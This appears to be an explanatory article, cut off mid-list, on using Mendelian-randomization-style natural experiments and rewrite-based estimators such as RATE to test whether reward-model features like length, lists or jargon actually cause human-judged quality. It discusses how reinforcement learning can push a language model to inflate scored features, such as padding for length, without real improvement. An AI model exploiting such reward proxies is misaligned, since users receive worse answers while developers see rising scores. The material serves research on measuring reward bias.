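# Testing whether the features a reward model relies on cause human-judged quality, using natural variation

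## Reward models, confounding and the logic of Mendelian randomization

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's responses to predict how people would judge them. Developers train it on human judgements and then use it so that they don't have to ask a person about every response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for shaping the behaviour of chatbots, a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Whatever raises the score therefore tends to become more common in the language model's writing.

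Reward models learn to rely on features, which are measurable properties of a response such as its length, its use of bullet points or the amount of flattery in it. Some features affect how people judge a response, while others are only correlated with the ones that do. Epidemiologists face the same problem with biomarkers, measurable substances in the body that are correlated with disease but may not cause it. One of their methods, Mendelian randomization, treats inherited genetic variation as a natural experiment. Researchers can use the same reasoning to test a reward model's features, with chance differences in how AI systems write in place of genetic variation.

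### How a reward model learns from choices

The usual training data are choices between two responses. A person reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. Developers then assume that each response has some reward in the person's mind and that the choice follows the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, write it in this way for a response A and a response B to the same prompt:

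P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the reward. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the recorded choices. In the example, the penalty for one choice is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. Each recorded choice therefore pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, most strongly when the prediction was most wrong.

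The formula does not account for why people choose a response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people care about thoroughness but not length. In each of 100 pairs, one response is more thorough, and people pick it 80% of the time. The more thorough response is also the longer one in 90 of the pairs. The longer response then wins in 72 of those 90 pairs and 2 of the other 10, so a reward model that used only length would predict 74 of the 100 choices correctly. If a reward model could measure thoroughness perfectly, length would not improve its predictions. But thoroughness is hard to measure from the text and length is easy, and as long as the measure of thoroughness is imperfect, giving length some weight reduces the penalty.

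### Confounding

Thoroughness in this example is a confounder because it influences both the feature and the judgement, so the two are correlated without one causing the other. Confounders can also lie outside the response. Suppose a service asks users to rate single responses from 1 to 5 (the numbers are again invented). Half the prompts ask for tutorials and come from generous raters, who give 4.2 on average. The other half are quick factual questions from stricter users, who give 3.4 on average. Length has no effect on anybody's rating, but tutorials need long answers, so 80% of the responses to tutorial prompts are long, against 20% of the responses to factual ones. Long responses then average 4.04 and short ones 3.56. An analyst who compared the two would conclude that length raises ratings by almost half a point, when the difference is entirely due to the users.

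Having users choose between two responses removes this problem, because a generous user is generous to both. Adding to the reward any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out. But the choices still reflect differences in taste. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts and lay users write their own prompts. The experts ask about niche topics, get complex answers full of jargon, and prefer such answers because of their profession. Pairs with a lot of jargon therefore reach mainly the people who like it, and a reward model trained on the pooled choices may learn to score jargon highly for everybody.

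Testing a reward model on data like its training data can miss the damage done by correlated qualities. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed this with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each response has scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated artificial preferences from a known rule that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, then trained reward models on the texts without revealing the scores. They also varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training data. As it rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the correlation was reversed, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The correlation in the original dataset is 0.63, so the problem does not require an extreme case.

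A further experiment tested confounding by the user, using a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons to which other researchers had added synthetic labels so that every pair was labeled under both objectives. When users who cared about helpfulness wrote only requests for assistance, and users who cared about harmlessness wrote only provocative prompts, all three reward models tested scored just below 55% accuracy on the combinations of objective and prompt type missing from training. Accuracy recovered as the experimenters weakened the link between objective and prompt type. Two of the models processed the text separately from the user's objective and did better than the plain one, but no design solved the problem when the link was total. The labels were simulated and the objectives known, whereas a real service does not record each user's objective, so an analyst cannot adjust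 for it.

### Chance at conception

Epidemiologists rarely have a full list of confounders either. People with a favourable level of some biomarker may also exercise more, eat better or have more money, and early disease may alter the biomarker. The cleanest remedy is a randomized trial, which assigns treatment by chance so that confounders balance out between the groups. For many biomarkers such a trial would be slow, expensive or unethical, and for some no drug exists to test.

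Mendelian randomization uses the random inheritance of genes as a natural experiment. A person carries two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and the copies may be different versions, called alleles. Chance determines which of a parent's two copies a child receives when egg and sperm cells form. Suppose an allele slightly raises a biomarker. A parent with one copy of it passes it to about half of their children, regardless of how those children will later eat or exercise. The children who inherit it form a natural treatment group, and their siblings who do not form a control group. Later illness cannot change which allele a child inherited, so a link between the allele and a disease cannot be explained by the disease changing the biomarker.

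The comparison is exact only within families. Because family data are scarce, most published studies compare unrelated people and treat the population as one large, well-mixed family. This can give wrong results when an allele is more common in one ancestry group than another and the groups differ in diet or wealth.

In the language of statistics the allele is an instrument. Economists have used the military draft lottery as another, since it pushed some men into service and not others by the luck of the draw. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference*, give the three conditions that an instrument has to meet:

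- Relevance: the instrument moves the exposure, here the biomarker.
- Independence: the instrument is unrelated to the confounders, as it would be if somebody had assigned it at random.
- Exclusion: the instrument affects the outcome only through the exposure.

In a diagram of the conditions, arrows run from the allele to the biomarker, from the biomarker to the disease, and from the confounder to both the biomarker and the disease. The causal inference depends on two arrows being absent. Independence requires that nothing connect the confounder with the allele, and exclusion requires that no arrow run directly from the allele to the disease.

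Researchers can directly test only relevance, by measuring whether carriers have a different level of the biomarker. They have to argue for independence and exclusion, supported by indirect checks such as whether carriers differ in age, weight or smoking. Exclusion most often fails because of pleiotropy, where one variant affects several traits.

### The Wald ratio

With a valid instrument, the size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Write Y for the outcome, X for the exposure and Z for the instrument, which is 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else. Suppose that each unit of X changes Y by the same amount β in every person:

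Y = a + βX + ε

The term ε contains everything else that affects the outcome Y, including the confounders. Because the confounders also influence X, X and ε are correlated, and a plain regression of Y on X mixes the effect of X with that of ε. This is why the plain comparison in the invented tutorial example gave 0.48 when the true effect was zero.

Now take the average of Y separately for carriers and non-carriers:

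E[Y | Z=1] = a + β E[X | Z=1] + E[ε | Z=1]

E[Y | Z=0] = a + β E[X | Z=0] + E[ε | Z=0]

Exclusion is the reason why Z has no term of its own in these equations. Independence makes the average of ε equal in the two groups, so it disappears when one line is subtracted from the other, along with a. What remains is

E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0] = β (E[X | Z=1] − E[X | Z=0])

Relevance guarantees that the bracket on the right is not zero, which permits division:

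β = (E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0]) / (E[X | Z=1] − E[X | Z=0])

This is the Wald ratio, the instrument's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the exposure. The ratio does not depend on the confounders, so estimating it does not require measuring them.

Suppose the operator of the invented rating service tosses a coin for each prompt and, on heads, adds a hidden instruction to answer at length. The share of long responses is 50% on tails and 80% on heads. The toss doesn't depend on who is asking, so both groups contain the same mix of generous and strict users. Because length has no effect on ratings, the average is 3.8 in both groups, and the Wald ratio is 0 divided by 0.3, which correctly gives zero. If long responses did raise ratings by 0.1 points, the average would be 0.03 higher on heads and the ratio would be 0.1.

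The three conditions are enough to test whether there is any effect. Estimating its size requires a further assumption. The simplest is that the effect β is the same for everybody, which is implausible for most exposures, human taste included. For an exposure that is either present or absent, Yao and colleagues describe a weaker assumption, that the instrument changes the exposure in the same direction for everyone it affects. The ratio then gives the average effect among those whose exposure the instrument changed. In the rating service, these would be the prompts that got a long answer because of the coin, and the result may not hold for prompts that would have had a long answer anyway.

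### HDL and LDL cholesterol

The best-known use of the method concerns two kinds of cholesterol. Observational studies had found that people with more LDL cholesterol have more heart attacks and that people with more HDL cholesterol, often called good cholesterol, have fewer. Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, used genetic variants to test whether both associations were causal.

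Their observational figures came from cohorts of more than 25,000 people. LDL one standard deviation higher was associated with 54% higher odds of heart attack (odds ratio 1.54). The same difference in HDL was associated with 38% lower odds (odds ratio 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.66). These figures made a drug that raised HDL look very promising.

The first instrument was a variant in LIPG, the gene for endothelial lipase. About 2.6% of people carry the variant. Their HDL is 0.14 mmol/L higher on average, roughly 0.29 standard deviations, and the researchers found no significant difference in LDL, triglycerides, blood pressure, body mass or the other risk factors they checked. If HDL protected the heart as strongly as the observational data implied, carriers should have had an odds ratio of 0.62 raised to the power 0.29, which is 0.87, or a 13% reduction in odds. Among 20,913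 people who had had a heart attack and 95,407 who had not, the odds ratio for carriers was 0.99, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.11. The Wald ratio, calculated on the log scale, is log(0.99) divided by 0.29, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.97 for each standard deviation of HDL. The study had a 90% chance of detecting the expected reduction, so the null result is unlikely to be due to a small sample.

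A second test combined 14 common variants that raise HDL and show no sign of affecting LDL or triglycerides. An increase of one standard deviation in HDL from these variants gave an odds ratio of 0.93, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.26. The same procedure with 13 variants specific to LDL gave 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69). The LDL result helps in interpreting the HDL result because it showed that the method could detect an effect in data of this kind.

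Earlier work on rare mutations in another gene, ABCA1, had suggested the same conclusion. According to the review *HDL in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, carriers of these mutations have HDL levels 17 mg/dL lower throughout their lives. In observational data, a difference of that size was associated with a 70% higher hazard of heart disease, but the carriers' odds ratio for heart disease was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.53 to 1.62). That interval is wide, so this result alone is weak evidence.

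Drug trials then supplied the comparison that reward-model research still lacks. In the AIM-HIGH trial, niacin raised HDL from about 35 to 42 mg/dL in patients already taking statins, and HPS2-THRIVE tested niacin with a companion drug in more than 25,000 people. *HDL Function Versus Small Dense LDL* reports that neither trial found fewer cardiovascular events. Niacin changes several blood fats at once, so dalcetrapib, which raised HDL by 30% without changing LDL, is a more informative case. It made no difference to events over 2.6 years in 15,871 patients who had recently had an acute coronary syndrome, and *The Role of Emerging Risk Factors in Cardiovascular Outcomes* calls this the purest test of the HDL hypothesis. A related drug, torcetrapib, raised HDL and lowered LDL, but cardiovascular events increased by 25%. *Atherosclerosis Residual Lipid Risk* attributes the increase to other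 effects of the drug, including a rise in blood pressure.

The results for LDL have been the opposite. Kausik Ray, a professor at Imperial College London who has led several lipid trials, told Campbell (2026), in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, that lowering LDL through five different biological pathways had brought a cardiovascular benefit of about 22% for every 38 mg/dL. The medical news site 2 Minute Medicine (2026), in *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events*, reports headline results from the ORION-4 trial, where patients who took inclisiran, an LDL-lowering drug, on top of standard treatment had fewer major cardiovascular events.

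*Biomedical consequences of elevated cholesterol-containing lipoproteins and apolipoproteins*, a later genetic analysis, estimated an odds ratio of 0.75 per standard deviation of HDL, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.80. As the paper notes, this falls inside the wide interval around 0.93, and it objects to citing the 2012 result as proof that HDL has no effect. But the estimate depends heavily on which variants an analysis includes. Voight and colleagues found six genetic regions where the allele that raised HDL was also associated with fewer heart attacks. All six also affected LDL or triglycerides, so an analysis that includes such variants can attribute the effects of these other fats to HDL. Taken with the drug trials, the evidence makes it very likely that the observational estimate of 0.62 exaggerated the benefit of raising HDL, but it does not show that the true effect is zero.

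Genetic evidence that something causes a disease also doesn't guarantee that a drug lowering it will help. Human genetics has long pointed to lipoprotein(a), another cholesterol-carrying particle, as a cause of heart disease. *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026), an American Heart Association announcement from November, reports that the drug pelacarsen lowered it by 78% in a trial of more than 8,300 adults with cardiovascular disease but did not change the time to a major cardiovascular event. Ray still regards the particle as a cause, and suggested in the interview with Campbell that treatment may have to start before disease is established, last longer, or go to patients with even higher levels. A variant and a drug can have different consequences even when both change the same biomarker, because the variant makes a small difference over a whole lifetime, whereas the drug makes a large one late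 in life, in people who are already ill and taking other drugs.

### From biomarkers to features

The parts of the method have fairly close counterparts in the study of reward models.

| Mendelian randomization | Test of a reward model's feature |
|---|---|
| Biomarker, such as HDL cholesterol | Feature, such as length |
| Disease | Judged quality: the rating or preference a person gives |
| Genetic variant | Source of variation, such as the randomness of sampling, a randomly assigned model or a changed system prompt |
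| Siblings | Responses to the same prompt |
| Confounder, such as diet or wealth | Confounder, such as a generous user or an easy prompt |
| Risk score built from biomarkers | The reward model's score |
| Drug that raises the biomarker | Training that makes the feature more common |

Sampling is the closest analogue to genetic inheritance. A language model generates text in small pieces, drawing each at random from a set of weighted possibilities, so the same prompt yields a different response on each run. Two such responses resemble siblings because they share the prompt and the user and differ only by chance. The system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places before the conversation, can serve as an instrument when the operator changes it for reasons unrelated to who the users are or what they ask.

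The last two rows of the table show why the question matters. HDL is useful for estimating a patient's risk of heart attack, whether or not it affects that risk, but prescribing a drug to raise it is a mistake. Similarly, a reward model that gives weight to length may predict human choices quite accurately on current responses. Reinforcement learning then increases length, as the drug increases HDL, because longer responses score higher. If length only accompanied thoroughness, the scores will rise without users judging the responses to be better.

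The analogy is imperfect in several ways, some of which help the AI researcher. Unlike a conception, a prompt can be run again a thousand times, and a researcher can also edit the bullet points out of a finished response. Such experiments are easy here but unavailable to epidemiologists, so AI researchers need a reason to use natural variation as well. Its main advantages are that it concerns responses as models really write them, which an edited text may not resemble, and that companies already hold large numbers of human judgements on such responses.

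Reward model scores are also much easier to collect than human judgements, an imbalance that medicine does not match. A researcher can query a reward model without limit, and so can measure a feature's effect on the score to almost any precision. Human judges are slow and expensive, and they tire and disagree. In the Wald ratio, estimating the denominator, such as the effect of a system prompt on length, takes only computing time, while estimating the numerator requires people. Epidemiologists often estimate the two from separate datasets, a design called two-sample Mendelian randomization. The same design would suit reward models, with a very large unrated sample for the feature and a smaller rated one for the judgement, provided that both samples contain the same sort of prompts.

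Sampling a fresh response from a language model meets the independence condition better than genes do in a mixed population, because the random draw has no connection with the user. But it meets the exclusion condition much worse. A fresh sample rewrites the whole response, so the draw that made it longer may also have added an example, a caveat or a mistake. By contrast, parents pass on alleles of unlinked genes independently, so siblings who differ in one such gene are no more likely to differ in another.

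### The quality problem in Mendelian randomization papers

The reputation of Mendelian randomization has suffered. Research consortia publish tables of how strongly each genetic variant is associated with each trait, and free software can turn two such tables into a causal estimate within minutes. In *The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies*, Hemani, Stender and colleagues (2025) found around 16,000 papers in the biomedical index PubMed since the term first appeared there in 2003. They manually reviewed about a hundred of the most recent and judged that the large majority showed signs of low quality. At the *European Journal of Epidemiology*, which published their editorial, Mendelian randomization studies grew from 3.1% of submissions in 2020 to 13.0% in 2024.

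The editorial attributes this to incentives and tools. Some institutions expect even hospital doctors to publish in international journals, and paper mills, companies that sell quick manuscripts to people under that pressure, have started using the software. Annual users of one automated platform rose from about 20,000 in 2020 to 150,000 in 2025. Searches per user also rose steeply, which, according to the editorial, suggests that some researchers try many pairs of traits and report the ones that come out positive.

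The arithmetic in these papers is often sound. Burgess, Woolf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Addressing the credibility crisis in Mendelian randomization* that a study can follow every reporting guideline and still be useless because its question does not suit the method. In their standard example, a search of Western genomes might well find variants that predict chopstick use, but those variants would reflect ancestry and social background, and any disease they seemed to explain could be due to many other differences between the groups. Leg mass illustrates a subtler mistake. Variants that predict the mass of the left leg surely exist, but a link between them and a disease would hardly show that the left leg was responsible, rather than fat or muscle in general.

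Burgess and colleagues reply with a short checklist covering five failings: an unsuitable question, badly chosen variants, too little probing of the result, overconfident interpretation, and neglect of earlier research. The *European Journal of Epidemiology* now requires a completed STROBE-MR, a longer reporting checklist, before it sends a paper to reviewers, and *PLoS Genetics* has published its own editorial, Williams, Tang and colleagues' *Expectations for papers performing Mendelian randomization analyses* (2025). Good design helps more than checklists do. The work on alcohol that Burgess and colleagues hold up as a model uses variants in two genes that control how the body breaks alcohol down. In East Asian populations, these variants are associated with oesophageal cancer and blood pressure among men but not among women, who drink far less. If the variants caused disease by some route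 other than drinking, the associations should have appeared in women too.

Features of responses can be misused in the same ways. Software can count hundreds of them in a log of rated responses and estimate an effect for each, but most of those estimates would be misleading. A system prompt change that makes responses sound expert also changes other things about them, and an apparent effect of exclamation marks may really be an effect of enthusiasm. The alcohol design can also be used here. Suppose a changed system prompt adds bullet points, but some users read their responses in an interface that displays only plain running text. If the change affected those users' ratings too, bullet points could not be the whole explanation.

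### What researchers have done for reward models

No published study appears to have carried out the full procedure on a reward model. That would mean choosing a feature the score depends on, finding an instrument for it, arguing that the instrument meets the three conditions, estimating the feature's effect on human judgements, and comparing that effect with the weight the reward model gives the feature. The component methods exist, and researchers have applied several of them to related problems.

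Kobalczyk and van der Schaar supply much of the causal vocabulary by treating the features of a response as treatments and the user's objective as a confounder. They recommend changing how the reward model is designed and, above all, how data are collected, with researchers deliberately varying the features that people see. They also propose asking users to explain their choices, or inferring what users want from their history, so that analysts can adjust for the confounder. An instrument is a different remedy, and would be most useful for data that companies have already collected without any of these precautions, where the confounder went unrecorded and it is too late to ask users about it.

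## Stating the claim and measuring what moves the reward score

The claim that a reward model relies on bullet points could mean that adding bullet points to a response raises its score. Readers often also take it to mean that the reward model is making a mistake, which depends on whether bullet points change what people think of the response. These are separate causal questions, one about the reward score and the other about human judgement, and any combination of answers is possible. A correlation between bullet points and the score is not enough to answer either question.

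| Does the feature change the score? | Does it change human judgement? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Setting out an answer as a list |
| Yes | Little or not at all | Unnecessary jargon |
| Little or not at all | Yes | A bug in a program |
| No | No | Whether a film review starts with a vowel |

The examples of lists and jargon come from Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature at a time, scored both versions with four reward models, and asked three people to choose between the versions in each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models preferred lists about as often as people did, and disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half of the pairs and favoured the altered version far more often than people did.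 The difference in preference rates matters more here than the disagreement, since reward models and people preferred flattering answers at similar rates yet disagreed in about 40% of pairs.

Reward models can miss bugs in programs, which a person who ran the code would presumably care about. RM-Bench, a public test, measures whether reward models rank a correct response above an incorrect one that may differ from it only subtly. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that six reward models got between 52% and 58% of the programming comparisons right, where guessing would give 50%.

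### Isolated and bundled effects

Even after the outcome is settled, "the effect of a feature" is ambiguous because two real responses never differ in just one feature. Statisticians define causal effects using potential outcomes, the results that would follow from each possible treatment. Let Y(x) be the rating a person would give if shown response x. Each person has a Y(x) for every possible response, but a researcher only learns the one for the response that person read.

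Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, split a text into the feature, which is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and everything else, which can be written c. The isolated effect is then

isolated effect = E[Y(1, c) − Y(0, c)]

The average runs over people and over some chosen distribution of c, which has to be the same in both terms. For the bundled effect, let X₁ be a response that the language model writes to a prompt when it happens to include the feature, and X₀ one that it writes to the same prompt when it doesn't:

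bundled effect = E[Y(X₁) − Y(X₀)]

Here the rest of the response also changes, as it usually does when the model includes the feature. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) defines an effect of this kind for chatbots and recommendation systems.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that length adds nothing to a rating and a worked example adds 0.5 points. On the same prompts, 70% of a model's long responses contain a worked example, compared with 30% of its short ones. The isolated effect of length is therefore zero, while the bundled effect is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 0.2 points. Athey and colleagues show that, in a linear case, the two effects are equal if no other feature that matters varies with the one under study and users' own tastes don't alter its effect.

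The two effects are useful for different decisions. An operator deciding whether to steer a chatbot towards longer answers needs the bundled effect, as Athey and colleagues argue, because users would receive the worked examples along with the length. This assumes that steering produces the usual kind of long answer, but an instruction to write at length might produce padding instead. A developer deciding how much weight a reward model should give to length needs the isolated effect, because if length itself is rewarded, a language model can learn to write longer answers without the worked examples.

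Taken literally, though, the isolated effect is impossible to estimate. Ben-Michael and Branson (2026), in *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments*, point out that a text determines whether it has the feature, so once every other aspect of the text is fixed, only one of the two versions can exist. Taking the bullet points out of an answer also changes its line breaks and its character count, and usually some of its wording. Their solution is to choose a set of other characteristics, φ, and to compare responses that match on those:

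isolated effect relative to φ = E[μ(1, φ) − μ(0, φ)]

In this formula, μ(1, φ) is the average rating of responses that have the feature and characteristics φ, and μ(0, φ) is the average for responses with the same characteristics but without the feature. Anything left out of φ remains part of the estimated effect, so anyone who claims to have isolated an effect has to state what they isolated it from. Adding more characteristics to φ isolates the feature better, but eventually they reveal whether the feature is present, leaving no comparable responses without it. Lin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between fidelity and overlap.

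The average effect also depends on which responses it covers. Lists may improve the kinds of answers that usually contain them but make a letter of condolence worse, so the average effect among responses that have lists can differ from the average effect among all responses.

### Rewriting a response twice

A reward model will score any text, so a researcher with two versions of a response, one with the feature and one without, can observe both outcomes. Nothing about the user can confound the comparison. Measuring the effect on the score therefore needs no natural experiment, but the difficulty is producing the second version.

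The simplest way to estimate a feature's effect on the reward score is to average the scores of existing responses that have the feature and subtract the average for those that don't. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls this the naive estimator. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, the estimated effect of negative sentiment will include the effect of the typos. A larger dataset doesn't help if typos and sentiment are still correlated in it.

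An obvious improvement is to tell a language model to change only the feature in each response, and to compare the scores before and after, but language models also clean up other things as they rewrite. GPT-4o, the rewriter in these experiments, nearly always corrected typos, whether or not the instructions mentioned them.

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, deals with this by rewriting the response a second time, back to its original state on the feature, and comparing the two rewrites with each other. Write R(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, and Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) for rewrites of y with and without the feature. For a response that has the feature, the estimated effect is

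R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

and for a response that lacks it,

R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Averaging the first quantity gives the effect among responses that had the feature, and averaging the second gives the effect among those that did not. The overall estimate is the mean of these two averages, weighted by group size.

To see why the second rewrite helps, suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a positive tone and subtracts 2 for typos, and the rewriter always fixes typos. The original is a positive review with typos.

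| Version | Tone | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Positive | Yes | −1 |
| Rewrite | Negative | No | 0 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Positive | No | 1 |

The true effect of a positive tone is +1. The single-rewrite estimate is the original minus the rewrite, −1 − 0 = −1, which has the wrong sign. The double-rewrite estimate is 1 − 0 = +1.

For a negative original with typos, the single-rewrite estimate would be 1 − (−2) = 3, which is too high. If positive and negative reviews were equally numerous and had typos equally often, the errors would cancel and the average of −1 and 3 would be the correct 1. So in this example the single rewrite gives a wrong overall answer when typos are more common in either positive or negative reviews, which is also when the naive estimator fails.

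The double rewrite assumes that the rewriter's side changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. It also assumes that the reward is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the feature and on whatever the rewriter leaves alone, and another that depends on what the rewriter alters by accident. The accidental part then has the same average in both rewrites, so it cancels on average when one score is subtracted from the other. Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the estimator is unbiased and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses.

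Both assumptions can fail. If the rewriter in the example fixed typos only when making a review positive, the negative rewrite would keep them and score −2, the second rewrite would score 1, and the estimate would be 3. Additivity fails if typos lower the score of a positive review by 2 points but don't affect a negative one. The double-rewrite estimate would still be +1, the effect of tone in clean text, even though a positive tone lowers the score by 1 in the original text, which has typos.

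### Experiments with RATE

Reber and colleagues first tested the method by estimating how much starting a film review with a vowel changes its score from an open reward model. This effect should be about zero. They added typos only to the IMDB reviews that began with a vowel. As they added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became increasingly negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6, while the rewrite that no longer began with a vowel and the rewrite of that rewrite both scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate for this review is therefore −2.0 and the double-rewrite estimate is zero.

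A second test treated a sentiment classifier as if it were a reward model. Length should hardly affect whether the classifier calls a review positive. The researchers selected about 9,000 reviews in different proportions, from no correlation between length and sentiment to a dataset in which every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate followed the correlation. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate fell as the correlation grew, while the double-rewrite estimate did not. A third experiment measured the effect of helpfulness. The true effect was unknown but should not have depended on how the researchers selected the data. The naive estimate rose as they strengthened the correlation between helpfulness and complexity, whereas RATE's estimate stayed roughly constant.

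On leading open reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. They also re-examined a reward model designed to reduce several biases, including length bias. The RATE estimates suggested that it had improved less than the naive estimates implied, and that it might now penalize complexity.

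The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers from a question-and-answer dataset with the scores of all three versions. For one answer, a list of the advantages of solid-state drives, the original scored 0.134, a longer rewrite 0.174 and a shortened version of that rewrite 0.163. Most of the gain survived the shortening, so it must have come from something other than length, such as the tidier layout. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of length is positive for all eight answers and averages 0.019. The double-rewrite estimate is positive for five and negative for three, and averages 0.002. Eight answers are too few to settle the size of the effect, but they show how much a rewriter's tidying can add to the estimate.

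The conclusion about length also depends on the first assumption, which is harder to defend for length than for most features. A rewriter has to add something to lengthen an answer and remove something to shorten it, so its side changes probably do differ between the two. In that case, RATE measures the effect of length as GPT-4o adds and removes it. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who built their pairs with the same double-rewrite procedure, found a 60.1% preference for the wordier version. A model with no preference would be at 50%, so this is consistent with a real but modest effect.

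Some features can't be tested this way. When the researchers tried to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewriter produced a question about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". There is also no objective standard for a good rewrite, so somebody has to read a sample. The rewrites are cheap, at about $60 for both rewrites of 25,000 reviews.

Plausible explanations of a score are often wrong if they haven't been tested this way. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to explain why a reward model had scored one response above another. An explanation passed if adding the named behaviour to the lower-scoring response raised its score and removing it from the higher-scoring one lowered its score. Even after the models were trained on the results of such tests, only 38% to 48% of their explanations passed. The researchers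 used single rewrites, but requiring both results gives some protection, because a rewriter that improves every response would tend to pass the first test and fail the second.

### Intervening inside the reward model

A researcher can also leave the text alone and change the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat such an activation as a mediator, a step on the causal path from input to output. Its indirect effect on a result m for input x is

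m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where z₁ is the activation's natural value, z₂ is a value that the researcher imposes, and "do" marks the intervention. For a reward model, m is the score.

Rewriting the text measures a feature's total effect on the score, whereas intervening on activations measures how much of that effect passes through particular activations. Intervening also requires no rewriter during testing. Finding the right activations is hard because each one usually responds to many properties of the text. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a large set of internal features, only a few of which are active at once.

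To find the internal features that respond to formatting, Sun and colleagues generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one formatted and one plain. They picked the ten features that differed most strongly and consistently between the two versions, then set them to zero while the reward model scored new responses. On the RM-Bench comparisons where the wrong answer has the better formatting, accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on average across six reward models. It fell by 5.1 points where good formatting usually accompanies the correct answer, and by about 1 point where both answers have the same formatting. We would expect this pattern if the ten features raise the scores of formatted responses.

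These activations account for only part of formatting's effect. In one of the six models, accuracy was 41.6 points higher on comparisons where formatting helps than on those where it misleads, and the intervention reduced this gap to 27.4 points. If formatting had stopped mattering, the gap should have nearly closed, so the remaining gap must come from formatting's effect on other activations or from other differences between the responses.

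Internal interventions also have side effects. When Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain activations, without using an autoencoder, overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, not far from guessing. Passing the activations through the autoencoder without zeroing anything was alone enough to shift scores by between 0.65 and 1.14 points, so the right baseline is the score after that step, not the original score.

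How well an internal feature predicts an output is also a poor guide to what happens when a researcher changes the feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the coefficients used to select internal features in four language models with the effects of adjusting those features. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times larger than the effects, and 21% to 50% of the coefficients, depending on the model, had the opposite sign to the effects. Building the reward model differently can reduce the problem. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a design whose score is a weighted sum of internal features, so changing one weight affects only responses in which that feature is active. The weight shows exactly how the score uses the feature, although the feature's name is still an interpretation of the texts that activate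 it.

### Adding the human judges

Experiments that rewrite responses or adjust activations, however carefully, measure only changes in the reward model's score. Because the results don't depend on human judgments, they can show that jargon raises the score by some amount, but not whether that amount is too large.

A difference in reward scores implies a testable prediction about which answer people will choose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if turning an answer into a list raises its score by 0.5, the reward model predicts that people will choose the list over the original σ(0.5), or 62%, of the time. This conversion works only if the scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, and not every reward model's are.

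One way to check the prediction is to show people the rewritten pairs, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. But people may react differently to a feature that a rewriter has added on its own than to the same feature in an ordinary response. In the reward models' training data, when only one of the two responses contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, jargon had a less favourable correlation with people's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature is more noticeable in isolation than in ordinary responses, where it occurs along with other things. For instance, jargon in an ordinary response may accompany real expertise, in which case people would respond to it more favourably than to jargon added on its own.

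With human judgements, half of the comparison is also missing again, because the data include each person's choice only for the pair that person saw. If people write their own prompts, the confounding by taste that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe also returns.

### Writing the claim down

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on the internals of AI models often draws stronger conclusions than its evidence supports, and that researchers should state the exact quantity they want to estimate and the interventions that define it. For a claim about a reward model's feature, this means settling five things before looking at the results:

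- **Feature:** what it is, and the rule for deciding whether a response has it.
- **Prompts:** the population the claim covers, such as programming questions or requests for advice.
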